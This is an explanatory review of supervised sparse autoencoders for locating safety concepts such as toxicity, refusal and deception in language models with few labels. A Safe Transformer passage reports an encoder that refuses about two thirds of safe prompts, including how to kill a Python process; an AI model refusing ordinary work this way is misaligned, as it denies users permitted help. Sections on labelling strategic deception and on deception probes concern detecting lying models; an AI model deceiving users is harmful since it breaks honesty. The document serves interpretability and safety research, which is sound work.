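# Supervised autoencoders for finding safety-relevant features in language models when labels are few

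## Activations, autoencoders and the shortage of labels

An autoencoder is a neural network that encodes its input into an internal code and then reconstructs the input from that code. A supervised autoencoder also predicts a label from the same code. Researchers have used supervised autoencoders since at least the 2000s, at first on data such as text documents. More recently, several groups have applied them to the internal states of large language models. They hope to give a concept such as toxicity, deception or refusal a single unit in the code that people can read and perhaps turn up or down. How useful this is depends a good deal on how many labelled examples exist. There are hundreds of thousands for toxic text, but few for deception that anyone fully trusts.

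### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model, this vector has 1,024 entries. The layers pass information along the residual stream, a running vector for each token. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) describes how, within each layer, the attention block reads from the stream and writes back to it, and then the feed-forward block does the same. The stream at a given layer therefore holds what all the earlier layers have added, which makes it a natural place to look for concepts.

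What would a concept look like there? *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats the features of an input as directions in activation space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the work since then, write the activation as a weighted sum,

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. If "this text is in French" is a feature, a French sentence has a large $f_i$ and its activation lies further along $w_i$. This is a hypothesis about trained networks and it may fail. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the linear structure into its architecture for exactly that reason: in a standard model it may or may not emerge. Some features also need more than one direction. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane.

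A space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store the surplus in directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. The price is interference. If the directions have length one, reading off feature $i$ gives

$$w_i^\top h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\, (w_i^\top w_j),$$

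so a feature of strength 10 whose direction overlaps with $w_i$ by 0.1 adds a false reading of 1. Most features are absent from most inputs, so most terms of the sum are zero and the network gets away with it.

In an extreme case, two rare, non-negative features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions. A linear readout mixes them, and Shi and colleagues show that it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer. This supports using a nonlinear encoder when the aim is to recover the strength of every feature. The argument is weaker when the aim is only to detect whether one feature is present, because a threshold on a linear readout can also do that.

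### The linear probe

The most direct way to find a direction for a named concept is to fit one to labelled examples. A linear probe is a linear classifier on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. For deception, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write it as

$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

Here $y=1$ marks a deceptive response, $w$ is a vector of weights, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. Another version uses less compute by skipping the optimisation and setting $w$ to the average activation of the deceptive responses minus the average activation of the truthful ones.

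In a 1,024-dimensional space, a linear classifier can separate any labelling of up to 1,025 points, unless the points line up in some special way. Perfect accuracy on only fifty labelled training examples is therefore almost no evidence that a probe will work on new data, because many directions separate those examples and only some of them will also separate new ones.

Even a probe that does well on new data shows only that the property can be read from the activations. The model may not use it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable even in networks with random weights. They also describe an experiment in which removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

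### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no named concept and no labels. It tries to recover the whole list of directions at once from a large pile of activations. In its basic form it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $z$ is the code and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each latent owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. The code is usually much wider than the activation, so without some further constraint the network could simply copy its input. The constraint is sparsity, meaning that few latents may be active at once. One way to impose it is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents:

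$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to it. The L1 penalty has the side effect of shrinking the active latents. The TopK design controls the number of active latents directly by keeping the $k$ largest entries before decoding and setting the rest to zero. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) uses TopK to keep 13 of 256 latents, though 256 is an unusually small total. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with 116 and 93 active, respectively.

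These dictionaries of directions make activations easier to read. Ideally, each latent is monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single concept. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech and measured how much the four lists overlapped. The overlap was about 38% in the model itself and about 18% in the narrower SAE, which is much better but still high.

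None of this ensures a latent for a concept that somebody cares about, because the label $y$ does not appear in the loss. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, and Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, both propose supervised training for this reason. The loss favours directions that account for a lot of variance. If the SAE has no latent for a feature that appears with probability $p$ and strength $a$, at right angles to everything else, the average squared error rises by about $p a^2$. For a concept present in one activation out of ten thousand, at strength 1, that is 0.0001, and training will usually have larger errors to reduce. The loss can also favour directions that matter little to the model's output. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a cluster around a single high-variance direction, although scrambling that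 direction after the first token barely changed the output.

A concept that is represented may still not get its own latent, because it can split across several. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation. Splitting can happen even when there are no finer concepts to find. On artificial data made of two clusters, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

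Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose two features, "begins with S" and "is the word *short*", are at right angles and each has strength 1. If each has its own latent, both fire on *short* and the L1 penalty is 2. If the *short* latent's decoder direction carries both features instead, the S latent doesn't need to fire on that word. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty falls to 1 (or to 1.41, if every decoder direction must have length one), so the loss is lower even though the S latent now misses a word that begins with S. Shi and colleagues report this case in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S matched a probe well overall (F1 score of 0.81) but missed *short*. A latent for deception could similarly fail to fire on one common kind of lie while its strongest examples all looked right. Newer designs reduce the problem. One trains nested parts of the code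 to reconstruct the activation on their own. This cut first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points, but the training loss still has no term for the concept of interest.

### Adding labels to the loss

Supervised training supplies the missing term. With $N$ activations for reconstruction and $n$ that carry labels, the general objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{CE}\big(g(z_j),\,y_j\big), \qquad n \ll N .$$

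CE is the cross-entropy and $g$ turns the code into a prediction. In the simplest arrangement, $g$ reads a single reserved latent, assigned to the concept in advance. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between reconstruction and prediction, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a plain SAE. A reserved latent in a ReLU encoder computes $w^\top h + b$ and sets negative values to zero. Before that last step it has exactly the form of a linear probe, although training shapes $w$ differently.

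The gap between $n$ and $N$ can be very large. Common protocols train one SAE on 500 million tokens, whereas a label budget is the number of independently labelled prompts or conversations. A 300-token reply yields 300 activations but only one judgement about whether the reply was deceptive, so counting the activations as 300 labels exaggerates the evidence.

Much of the older literature concerns a different situation, in which every example has a label and $n = N$. Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, chose this purely supervised case deliberately. They wanted to know whether reconstruction improves prediction even when it brings in no extra data. Their theory covers a linear network whose code is narrower than its input, almost the reverse of a sparse autoencoder. (They also abbreviate "supervised autoencoder" to SAE. In interpretability work the letters now usually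 mean the sparse kind.)

Autoencoders have also been used for semi-supervised learning, where a few examples are labelled and many are not. *Semi-supervised Learning of Compact Document Representations with Deep Networks* (Ranzato and Szummer, 2008) trains stacked autoencoders on partly labelled collections of documents. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014) uses one reconstruction-type term for labelled data and another for unlabelled data. With these two terms alone, the classifier would learn only from the unlabelled examples, so the method adds a weighted classification loss on the labelled ones. *Variational Autoencoders for Semi-supervised Text Classification* (2016) applies the same three-part objective to text.

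Recent work on language models includes examples on both sides of this distinction. Härle and colleagues labelled every training prompt, while Yang and colleagues train without labels first and add them in a second phase. *TRACE* (2026), which uses a codebook of discrete concepts instead of an SAE, combines reconstruction with a loss that pushes tokens from harmful and safe responses towards different groups of concepts. *SAFER* (2025) calls the scarcity of safety-specific data a key challenge and trains in two stages, first on general text and then on a small safety dataset. Both stages use only reconstruction, so the safety data changes the SAE's training inputs but not its loss. A good result with $n = N$ is weak evidence about what happens when $n$ is a hundred and $N$ is in the millions.

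### Why some labels are scarce

Toxicity is relatively easy to label because an annotator can judge a sentence by reading it, and software can roughly do the same. Härle and colleagues took their toxicity scores from the Perspective API, an automatic scoring service. The BeaverTails dataset, which *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses to interpret its detector, has 330,000 annotated sentences in 14 safety categories. Even plentiful labels can be rough, however. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes safety annotation tasks as often broad and underspecified.

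Deception, by contrast, cannot be labelled from the text alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Applying that label requires knowing what the model represents as true and what it is trying to achieve. A model may state a falsehood because its training data is out of date. Another may give wrong answers to any user named Alice because its developers fine-tuned it to do so, which looks more like an automatic response than a strategy. Smith and colleagues also told Google's Gemini, in its system prompt, that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. The researchers interpret this to mean that the prompt changed what the model took to be true, in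 which case the false statement was not a lie.

Careful labelling excludes many possible examples of deception. Under the rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a false statement is not automatically deceptive, and the judge must withhold the label whenever an innocent explanation is plausible. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are more reliable, because a written plan to mislead leaves little doubt about intent. But they cover only deception that models put into words, and a detector trained on them may learn to recognise the wording rather than the deception.

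Examples are plentiful, but few have labels that would hold up if someone disputed the model's beliefs and aims. Moustafa and colleagues drew on a dataset of about 65,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration. They sampled 1,000 and at first kept to fabrications, because they judged omissions and exaggerations too ambiguous to use as a baseline.

Refusal is much closer to toxicity in this respect, because the reply is usually enough to label it, apart from borderline cases such as half an answer with a warning attached. We may not know whether the model weighed the request or merely reacted to a trigger word, but the label does not depend on that. In one of the test sets that Moustafa and colleagues use, someone asks a model whether it knows how to carry out a hazardous task, and it replies that it does not. This is easy to label as a refusal, but calling it deceptive requires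 establishing separately that the model did know.

### Three ways to spend the labels

Researchers with a small label budget have three main options:

- They can train the autoencoder with the labels, so that a reserved latent carries the concept and the remaining latents take up everything else in the activation.
- They can train an ordinary SAE without labels and use the labels only to find latents that already match the concept, much as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets to name SAE latents.
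- They can leave the autoencoder out and fit a linear probe to the raw activations.

Each option produces one direction or a few, so the dispute is mostly about how to find a good one. Does reconstructing millions of unlabelled activations help to locate a concept that accounts for very little of their variance? Which option detects the concept best in tests that actually limit the labels to tens or hundreds? Does the resulting unit respond to deception or refusal, or to something that happened to accompany it in the labelled examples, such as a role-play prompt or a dangerous topic? Does altering the unit while the model is running, a form of steering, change the model's behaviour in the intended way and leave it otherwise the same?

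## The case for training the autoencoder with labels

An engineer who wants a toxicity detector already knows which concept to look for, but an ordinary SAE does not use that knowledge during training. The resulting dictionary may have no latent for toxicity, several partial ones, or one that also fires on medical text. Researchers who favour training with labels consider this risk avoidable. In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) observe that anyone who removes a category from a model or corrects a known bias can name the target in advance, and conclude that this knowledge should shape the dictionary from the start.

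Unsupervised SAEs are also unstable. Two trained on the same activations with different random seeds can learn substantially different latents, so a toxicity latent found in one may have no counterpart in the other. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) take this to mean that an unsupervised SAE cannot guarantee a latent for any particular concept. A latent reserved for a labelled concept at least has the same position in every run, although its direction may still vary.

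### SCAR and its reserved latent

SCAR, short for Sparse Conditioned Autoencoder, is the earliest of the designs discussed here. Härle and colleagues introduced it in 2024. The language model stays frozen, and the autoencoder reads its activations. Latent 0 belongs to the labelled concept and the remaining latents are free. If $u_0 = w_0^\top h + b_0$ is the value of latent 0 before the activation function, the loss for one token is

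$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2}{\lVert h\rVert_2^2} \;-\; y\log\sigma(u_0) \;-\; (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(u_0)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the other two make up the binary cross-entropy. At $u_0=0$, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.69 for either label. Raising $u_0$ to 2 lowers the cross-entropy to 0.13 on a toxic token and raises it to 2.13 on a harmless one.

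The cross-entropy in this loss uses the pre-activation $u_0$, not the latent's final value. A ReLU turns every negative $u_0$ into zero and passes no gradient back, so a loss on the final value could not correct a latent that started out negative on toxic text. Activations differ greatly in size between layers and models, so the loss divides the reconstruction error by $\lVert h\rVert^2$ to make it a fraction of the activation's squared length. An error of a tenth adds 0.1 to the loss, which is close enough in scale to the 0.69 from a classifier that gives both labels equal probability that SCAR can add the two losses with equal weight.

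The cross-entropy loss depends only on the encoder weights $w_0$ and $b_0$. Only the reconstruction loss trains the decoder column of latent 0, so the column becomes the direction that best helps rebuild the activation when the latent is on. This design is attractive because the encoder detects the concept and the decoder supplies a direction for steering.

The labels are for whole prompts, but the autoencoder trains on tokens, so every token gets the label of its prompt. A language model reads from left to right, so the activation for the third word carries no information about an insult in the twelfth, yet it is still labeled "toxic". Härle and colleagues argue that such errors average out over a large set of tokens, because harmless words appear in both toxic and harmless prompts. That is reasonable with hundreds of thousands of prompts, but with fifty, a harmless word that happens to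 occur in three toxic prompts and no others looks like good evidence of toxicity. The problem is probably worse for deception, where a reply may contain one lie among nine true sentences.

Härle and colleagues tested SCAR on Llama-3-8B. They fitted decision trees that classify text by checking one latent at a time, and counted the nodes a tree needed to reach an F1 score of 0.9. With SCAR, the trees needed up to 98% fewer nodes than with an SAE trained without labels, so the training had concentrated the concept as intended.

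The latent's transfer to other data is more informative. After training on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of toxic and harmless text samples, it also detected toxicity in ToxicChat, which consists of messages people sent to a chatbot. A latent that had only learned quirks of the first dataset would have done poorly on the second. Altering the latent during generation also reduced the toxicity of the model's output by about 15% on average.

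### More concepts and a score for separation

Härle and colleagues followed SCAR with the Guided Sparse Autoencoder (G-SAE), which reserves one latent for each concept. They trained it for 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as user names and phone numbers. They trained on each dataset separately. The privacy data had labels for individual words, so the copying problem does not arise there. G-SAE replaces the ReLU with a sigmoid, which keeps every active latent between 0 and 1, the same range as the labels.

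The code has 24,576 latents, and 2,048 of them, or one in twelve, are active at once. This is far denser than the SAEs on Gemma-2-2B described earlier, which had around a hundred active latents.

The Feature Monosemanticity Score was devised to compare G-SAE with an ordinary SAE. It uses a decision tree trained to predict the concept from the latents. The tree first splits on the most informative latent, which predicts the concept with accuracy $a_0$. Two further measurements indicate how much information about the concept is in the other latents.

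For the local part, they remove that latent, train a new tree and record the accuracy $a_1$ of the best latent that remains. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing gives 0.5, so the largest possible drop is 0.5 and a factor of 2 stretches it to 1:

$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}} = 2\,(a_0 - a_1).$$

For the global part, they keep all the latents and let the tree use more and more of them. If $c_i$ is the accuracy at step $i$ and $n$ is the number of steps it takes to reach nearly perfect accuracy, then

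$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_0).$$

If extra latents add nothing, this equals 1. The score for one concept combines the three quantities,

$$\mathrm{FMS} = a_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}}+\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2},$$

and the overall score is the average over concepts. A variant removes the top five latents instead of one.

The paper's worked example is an SAE that another group trained on Llama-3-8B without labels. Its best latent has an accuracy of 0.75. Removing that latent lowers the best accuracy only to 0.70, so the local part is 0.10. Adding more latents raises the accuracy by 0.21 on average, so the global part is 0.79. The score is $0.75 \times (0.10+0.79)/2$, or about 0.33. The paper reports 0.34, apparently because it scores each of the three datasets and then averages the scores, whereas the calculation here uses values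 already averaged across the datasets.

Low scores are hard to interpret, because a dictionary with no information about a concept still scores 0.25. Its best latent is at chance, so $a_0=0.5$. Removing that latent changes nothing, so the local part is 0, and adding latents doesn't help, so the global part is 1. An appendix to the paper also gives a version with the harmonic mean, which would be 0 in this case because it heavily penalises a low value in either part. Härle and colleagues preferred the ordinary average because they wanted to reward a dictionary that does well on one part, and because small fluctuations near zero change the harmonic mean a lot.

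### What the labels improved

The average score rises from 0.27 for an ordinary SAE to 0.52 for G-SAE. The harmonic mean also rises, from 0.03 to 0.38. The gain for toxicity is much smaller, from 0.26 to 0.37. Härle and colleagues suspect that toxicity is too broad for one latent and might work better if split into hate speech and profanity.

For each of the 26 concepts, G-SAE's most informative latent was the one reserved for it. The reserved latents' accuracy averaged 0.86, against 0.70 for the best single latents of the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE needed 41 latents on average to match G-SAE's one, and hundreds for a few kinds of private information, including internet addresses and user names. In one example, where the text contains the user name "20jey.malov", the ordinary SAE's latents for user names and email addresses fire together or not at all, while in G-SAE only the user-name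 latent fires.

The published scores suggest that the concept is not isolated in its latent. For toxicity, G-SAE has $a_0=0.78$ and a local part of 0.14, so the second-best latent's accuracy, $a_1$, is 0.71. The same calculation gives about 0.72 for Shakespearean style and for private information. The best latents of the ordinary SAE score between 0.69 and 0.71. The labels therefore seem to have added one good latent, while the other latents carry about as much information about the concept as they would have without labels. This is unsurprising because the loss rewards the reserved latent for predicting the label but does not penalise other latents for doing the same.

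For toxicity, the runner-up latent activates on swear words, while the reserved latent activates throughout a toxic prompt. Härle and colleagues suggest adding a loss to reduce such correlations between latents, but leave it to future work.

There is also a problem with the baseline. They trained both G-SAE and the ordinary SAE from scratch on the small labelled datasets, for 100 passes each. The unlabelled SAE from the worked example had seen 8.5 billion tokens of general text, and it makes for a more demanding comparison:

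| Concept | Ordinary SAE, small dataset | G-SAE, small dataset | SAE trained on 8.5 billion tokens | The same SAE, fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Private information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

On toxicity, the large SAE scores higher than G-SAE even though it was trained without labels. The two differ in width as well as training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. But it does mean that the gain from 0.26 to 0.37 is partly due to a weak baseline. On the other two concepts, G-SAE scores well above the large SAE, and there the labels clearly helped.

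The last column shows what happens when G-SAE's loss is applied to the large SAE after its ordinary training, much as AlignSAE adds labels in a second phase. This costs a few million tokens, very little next to the original 8.5 billion, and it improves the score on all three datasets. (A table in the main text presents the scores before fine-tuning as those of a G-SAE trained with labels from the start. The appendix lists identical numbers for the unsupervised SAE, so the comparison is really between an SAE before and after its labels.)

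Fine-tuning the SAE makes the language model's predictions worse when the reconstructed activations are fed back into it. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the next token as well as before. The large SAE starts at 0.991. Fine-tuning on toxicity lowers the score only slightly, to 0.976, but fine-tuning on private information lowers it to 0.897. A shorter run on the private-information data lowers it only to 0.950 and still raises the monosemanticity score from 0.24 to 0.31. Someone with a good SAE and a modest number of labels would probably start with a shorter run.

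Härle and colleagues report that G-SAE, when trained from scratch, matches the ordinary SAE on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, and on several of the tests it does. On the benchmark's own classification tasks, the accuracy of the best single latent falls from 0.766 to 0.754 for the SAEs trained on toxicity data and rises by less than 0.01 for the other two. Labels for one concept therefore neither harm nor improve the latents for other concepts.

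The results for reconstruction are more mixed. The squared error rises from 0.328 to 0.407 on toxicity and doubles from 0.131 to 0.264 on private information, but stays the same on Shakespearean style. The next-token score still improves on private information and Shakespearean style, and is almost unchanged on toxicity. The two measures can differ because the squared error counts every direction in the activation, including those the language model hardly uses.

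The paper may present its absorption results as better than they are. The mean absorption fraction rises from 0.061 to 0.414 on private information and from 0.338 to 0.607 on toxicity. The table marks higher values as better, but they are worse if the metric measures what its name suggests, which is the share of a concept that other latents have absorbed.

### Is the comparison fair?

An obvious objection to the headline result is that G-SAE should be expected to score higher. The score measures how well a latent predicts toxicity labels, and G-SAE trained a latent to predict them, while the ordinary SAE was trained without them.

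Härle and colleagues reply that an ordinary SAE also needs labels. It has thousands of latents whose meanings are unknown, and finding the one for toxicity requires running labelled examples through it. They argue that the choice is only about when to use the labels, and that using them during training avoids the search.

This answers part of the objection. The ordinary SAE also uses labels when it is scored, because the decision tree uses them to pick the best of its 24,576 latents. The accuracies of 0.86 and 0.70 therefore fairly compare training on labels with choosing a latent by labels. But this reply depends on the assumption that both uses need the same number of labels. Choosing one latent from a fixed list is much simpler than fitting thousands of encoder weights, so it could plausibly succeed with fewer labels. Härle and colleagues used their full datasets throughout and did not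 test this.

The ordinary SAE also catches up with G-SAE if a classifier can use 41 of its latents, so its dictionary contains the information but spreads it out. This may not matter to someone who only needs a detector, but it does matter to someone who wants a single latent to inspect. The detection results also don't include a linear probe, the natural baseline for a latent trained on labels. For steering, the paper does compare G-SAE with several other methods, and G-SAE equals or beats all of them on success rate.

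A cleaner way to check whether the true labels matter is to train the same autoencoder on false ones. Stępień and colleagues did this in October 2026 with ClasSAE, a supervised autoencoder for image embeddings, by randomly permuting the class labels and changing nothing else. The cosine similarity between the classes associated with each latent in training and those it responded to on new images was 0.82 with true labels and 0.02 with permuted ones. The extra components therefore do not produce the agreement by themselves.

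The control with permuted labels also shows that the class information itself makes reconstruction worse. ClasSAE explained 93.4% of the variance of its inputs with true labels and 97.7% with permuted ones, slightly more than the 97.3% of an unsupervised SAE with the same sparsity rule.

### Sharing a concept among several latents

Some designs relax the strong assumption of one latent per concept, but the simplest extension keeps it and adds more concepts. Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend SCAR this way in *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse “Conditioned” Autoencoders*. Their method, M-SCAR, reserves eight latents in one SAE on Llama-3-8B for toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions. M-SCAR detected the concepts about as well as separate SCAR models for each one. For toxicity and Shakespearean style, the area under the ROC curve exceeded 0.90, meaning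 that a random positive example outranks a random negative one more than 90% of the time. Srivastava and colleagues do not know how many concepts fit into one SAE before performance drops, or what happens when the concepts are closely related. Closely related concepts matter for safety, where one might want separate latents for lying, flattery and evasion.

Concept-bottleneck SAEs combine supervised and unsupervised units. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit is trained to predict a named concept. In a version for vision models, researchers discard the less useful latents of a trained SAE and add concept units. Both the remaining latents and the new units steer the model better than the discarded latents do.

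ClassifSAE assigns a group of latents to a label, rather than just one. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) attach a small classifier to a subset of the autoencoder's latents and train the two together. The classifier receives only these latents as input, so training pushes task information into them and leaves the rest to support reconstruction. Training also penalizes any latent that fires on more than a tenth of the sentences in a batch. Without this penalty, some latents fired on much of the data and largely duplicated each other.

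The aim is to explain a decision in more detail than the label gives. In a model that sorts news articles by subject, ClassifSAE found one latent for technology companies and another for cybersecurity and spam. Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE on seven language models and four datasets. With ClassifSAE, the sentences that activated a given latent were consistently more alike. Switching off a latent also changed the model's decision more often in six of the seven models. For GPT-J, the rate was 12.0% with ClassifSAE and 9.0% with the TopK SAE. The exception was a Mistral model, where the rates were 11.3% and 11.6%.

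ClassifSAE needs between 10,000 and 100,000 sentences, but nobody has to label them by hand because the labels are the language model's own predictions. A developer can therefore label as much text as they have. However, these labels record the model's decision even when it is wrong. They are suitable for explaining why a model called a message offensive. A model that deceives its user does not normally label its output as deceptive, so the method usually has no deception labels to train on.

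ClasSAE goes furthest in letting classes share latents. Each latent has a separate trainable assignment for each class, so it can be assigned to several classes at once. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the score for the "Siamese cat" class is the share of active latents assigned to it. If 95 of 380 active latents are assigned to that class, the score is 0.25. Training raises the correct class's score relative to the others, which changes both the assignments and which latents become active.

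Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on ImageNet, where every training picture has one of a thousand labels. Used directly as classifiers, its three versions reached accuracies of 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.9%. An ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, whose latents they matched to classes only after training, reached 76.0%. Other unsupervised SAEs did much worse, one reaching only 0.2%. An unsupervised dictionary can therefore nearly match a supervised one, but not reliably, which supports the original complaint that training without labels is a gamble.

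A further test of ClasSAE removed the latents that mattered most for a class and checked whether a probe for that class failed while probes for other classes kept working. With 20 latents removed per class, the three versions of ClasSAE scored between 0.01 and 0.08, while most ordinary SAEs scored above 0.4. With 600 removed, ClasSAE scored up to 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the best ordinary SAE. Training with labels had separated the classes from each other but spread each one over hundreds of latents. Anyone who wants one readable unit for deception would need a loss that trains a single unit to represent a concept, as SCAR's does.

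### A supervised bit for refusal

Toxicity, writing style and news topics all have plenty of labels. Of these designs, the one in *Safe Transformer* is the closest to a safety decision. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) built it from a Llama model with one billion parameters. It has no SAE and does not keep the language model frozen. They insert a bottleneck halfway through the network, with one supervised bit, $s$, and a set of unsupervised bits. The model should help when $s=1$ and refuse when $s=0$.

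Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder learns to set the bit $s$ using 36,000 labelled prompts, half safe and half unsafe. In the second, the model trains on each of 9,000 ordinary prompts twice, once with $s=1$ and a helpful answer and once with $s=0$ and a stock refusal. The prompt is the same both times, so only the bit indicates which answer to produce.

The second stage worked when Feng and colleagues set the bit by hand on XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which many of the safe ones sound dangerous. With $s=0$ the model refused every prompt. With $s=1$ it answered 95.2% of the safe prompts and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%.

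The first stage did less well outside its own data. The encoder separated safe from unsafe prompts almost perfectly on held-out prompts from the training sources. On XSTest, when the encoder set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only about a third of the safe ones. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The safe training prompts came from a general instruction dataset and the unsafe ones from a safety dataset, so the encoder could easily tell them apart by alarming vocabulary.

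These results come from 36,000 labels, and an encoder trained on fewer would be unlikely to have learned a subtler rule. The case also shows that a supervised unit can be easy to read and fully control the output yet represent the wrong thing. The changes to the network also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 36.1% to 24.0%.

None of the designs described so far has a latent trained on deception.

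### When labels are scarce

Härle and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that G-SAE moves the need for supervision into training. They concede that this may not be feasible when labelled data are scarce, and labelling many concepts quickly becomes impractical. They propose using synthetic or semi-automatic labels. This should work well for private information, because software can generate any number of fake phone numbers, but it is harder for deception, because an automatic labeller would still have to establish what the model took to be true.

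A more hopeful result comes from a much smaller system. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained autoencoders to reproduce colours, each given as three numbers for red, green and blue. They wanted the concept "red" to lie along the first axis of a code with four or five dimensions. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples carried the label, or 0.09%, and they assigned it at random so that the same colour could appear both with and without it. If $\hat z$ is the code scaled to length one and $v$ is the chosen axis, each labelled example adds the penalty

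$$1 - \hat z \cdot v ,$$

which is zero when the code points exactly along the axis. The loss contains no negative examples. Every training example, labelled or not, also contributes to the reconstruction loss and to a term that keeps the codes from bunching together.

All 60 training runs produced the intended arrangement. Projecting out the first axis raised the error on red from 0 to 0.28, roughly the error expected if the decoder had returned grey, and did not affect lime or purple. Deleting the axis permanently was less selective and also ruined cyan, red's opposite. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this without additional labels by adding another penalty that pushed all examples away from the axis early in training, before the labelled ones came to occupy it. G-SAE's cross-entropy also keeps a reserved latent low when its concept is absent, but it requires labelled negative examples.

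The experiment shows that a few dozen labels can determine where a concept is represented in the code when tens of thousands of unlabelled examples organise the rest. But red is one of only three numbers in each input, so the autoencoder has to represent it well to reconstruct the input, whereas an SAE on a language model can leave out deception and still reconstruct the model's activations almost perfectly. The labels in the experiment only determine where red is represented.

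## The case for using labels only to choose features afterwards

The colour autoencoder needed only 83 labels because training it to reconstruct its inputs had already organised the rest of its representation. Researchers who keep labels out of training altogether train the whole dictionary on unlabelled text, then use the labels only to choose a latent.

The main argument is that trustworthy labels for deception are scarce, whereas a computer can produce millions of activations by running ordinary text through a language model. Often the dictionary already exists. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, for example, are public collections of SAEs for two families of open models. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) starts from a pretrained SAE for this reason, which makes it possible to analyse datasets far too small to train one.

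The same dictionary can also be used for many concepts. Someone who has found a toxicity latent and now wants one for flattery only has to run new labelled examples through the encoder. Labelling mistakes do less damage because they can lead someone to choose the wrong latent but can't distort the latents themselves. A person can also look at what a latent fires on before deciding whether to use it.

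This approach works only if the dictionary has a suitable latent, and it may not have one for a rare concept. Adding more relevant text to the SAE's training data can help, and that text doesn't need labels.

### Ranking the latents

Researchers usually run the labelled examples through the model and the SAE first, which gives each latent one value per token. They reduce these to one value per example by taking the last token's value, the maximum over all tokens, or the share of tokens on which the latent fires. They then rank the latents by how much these values differ between the classes.

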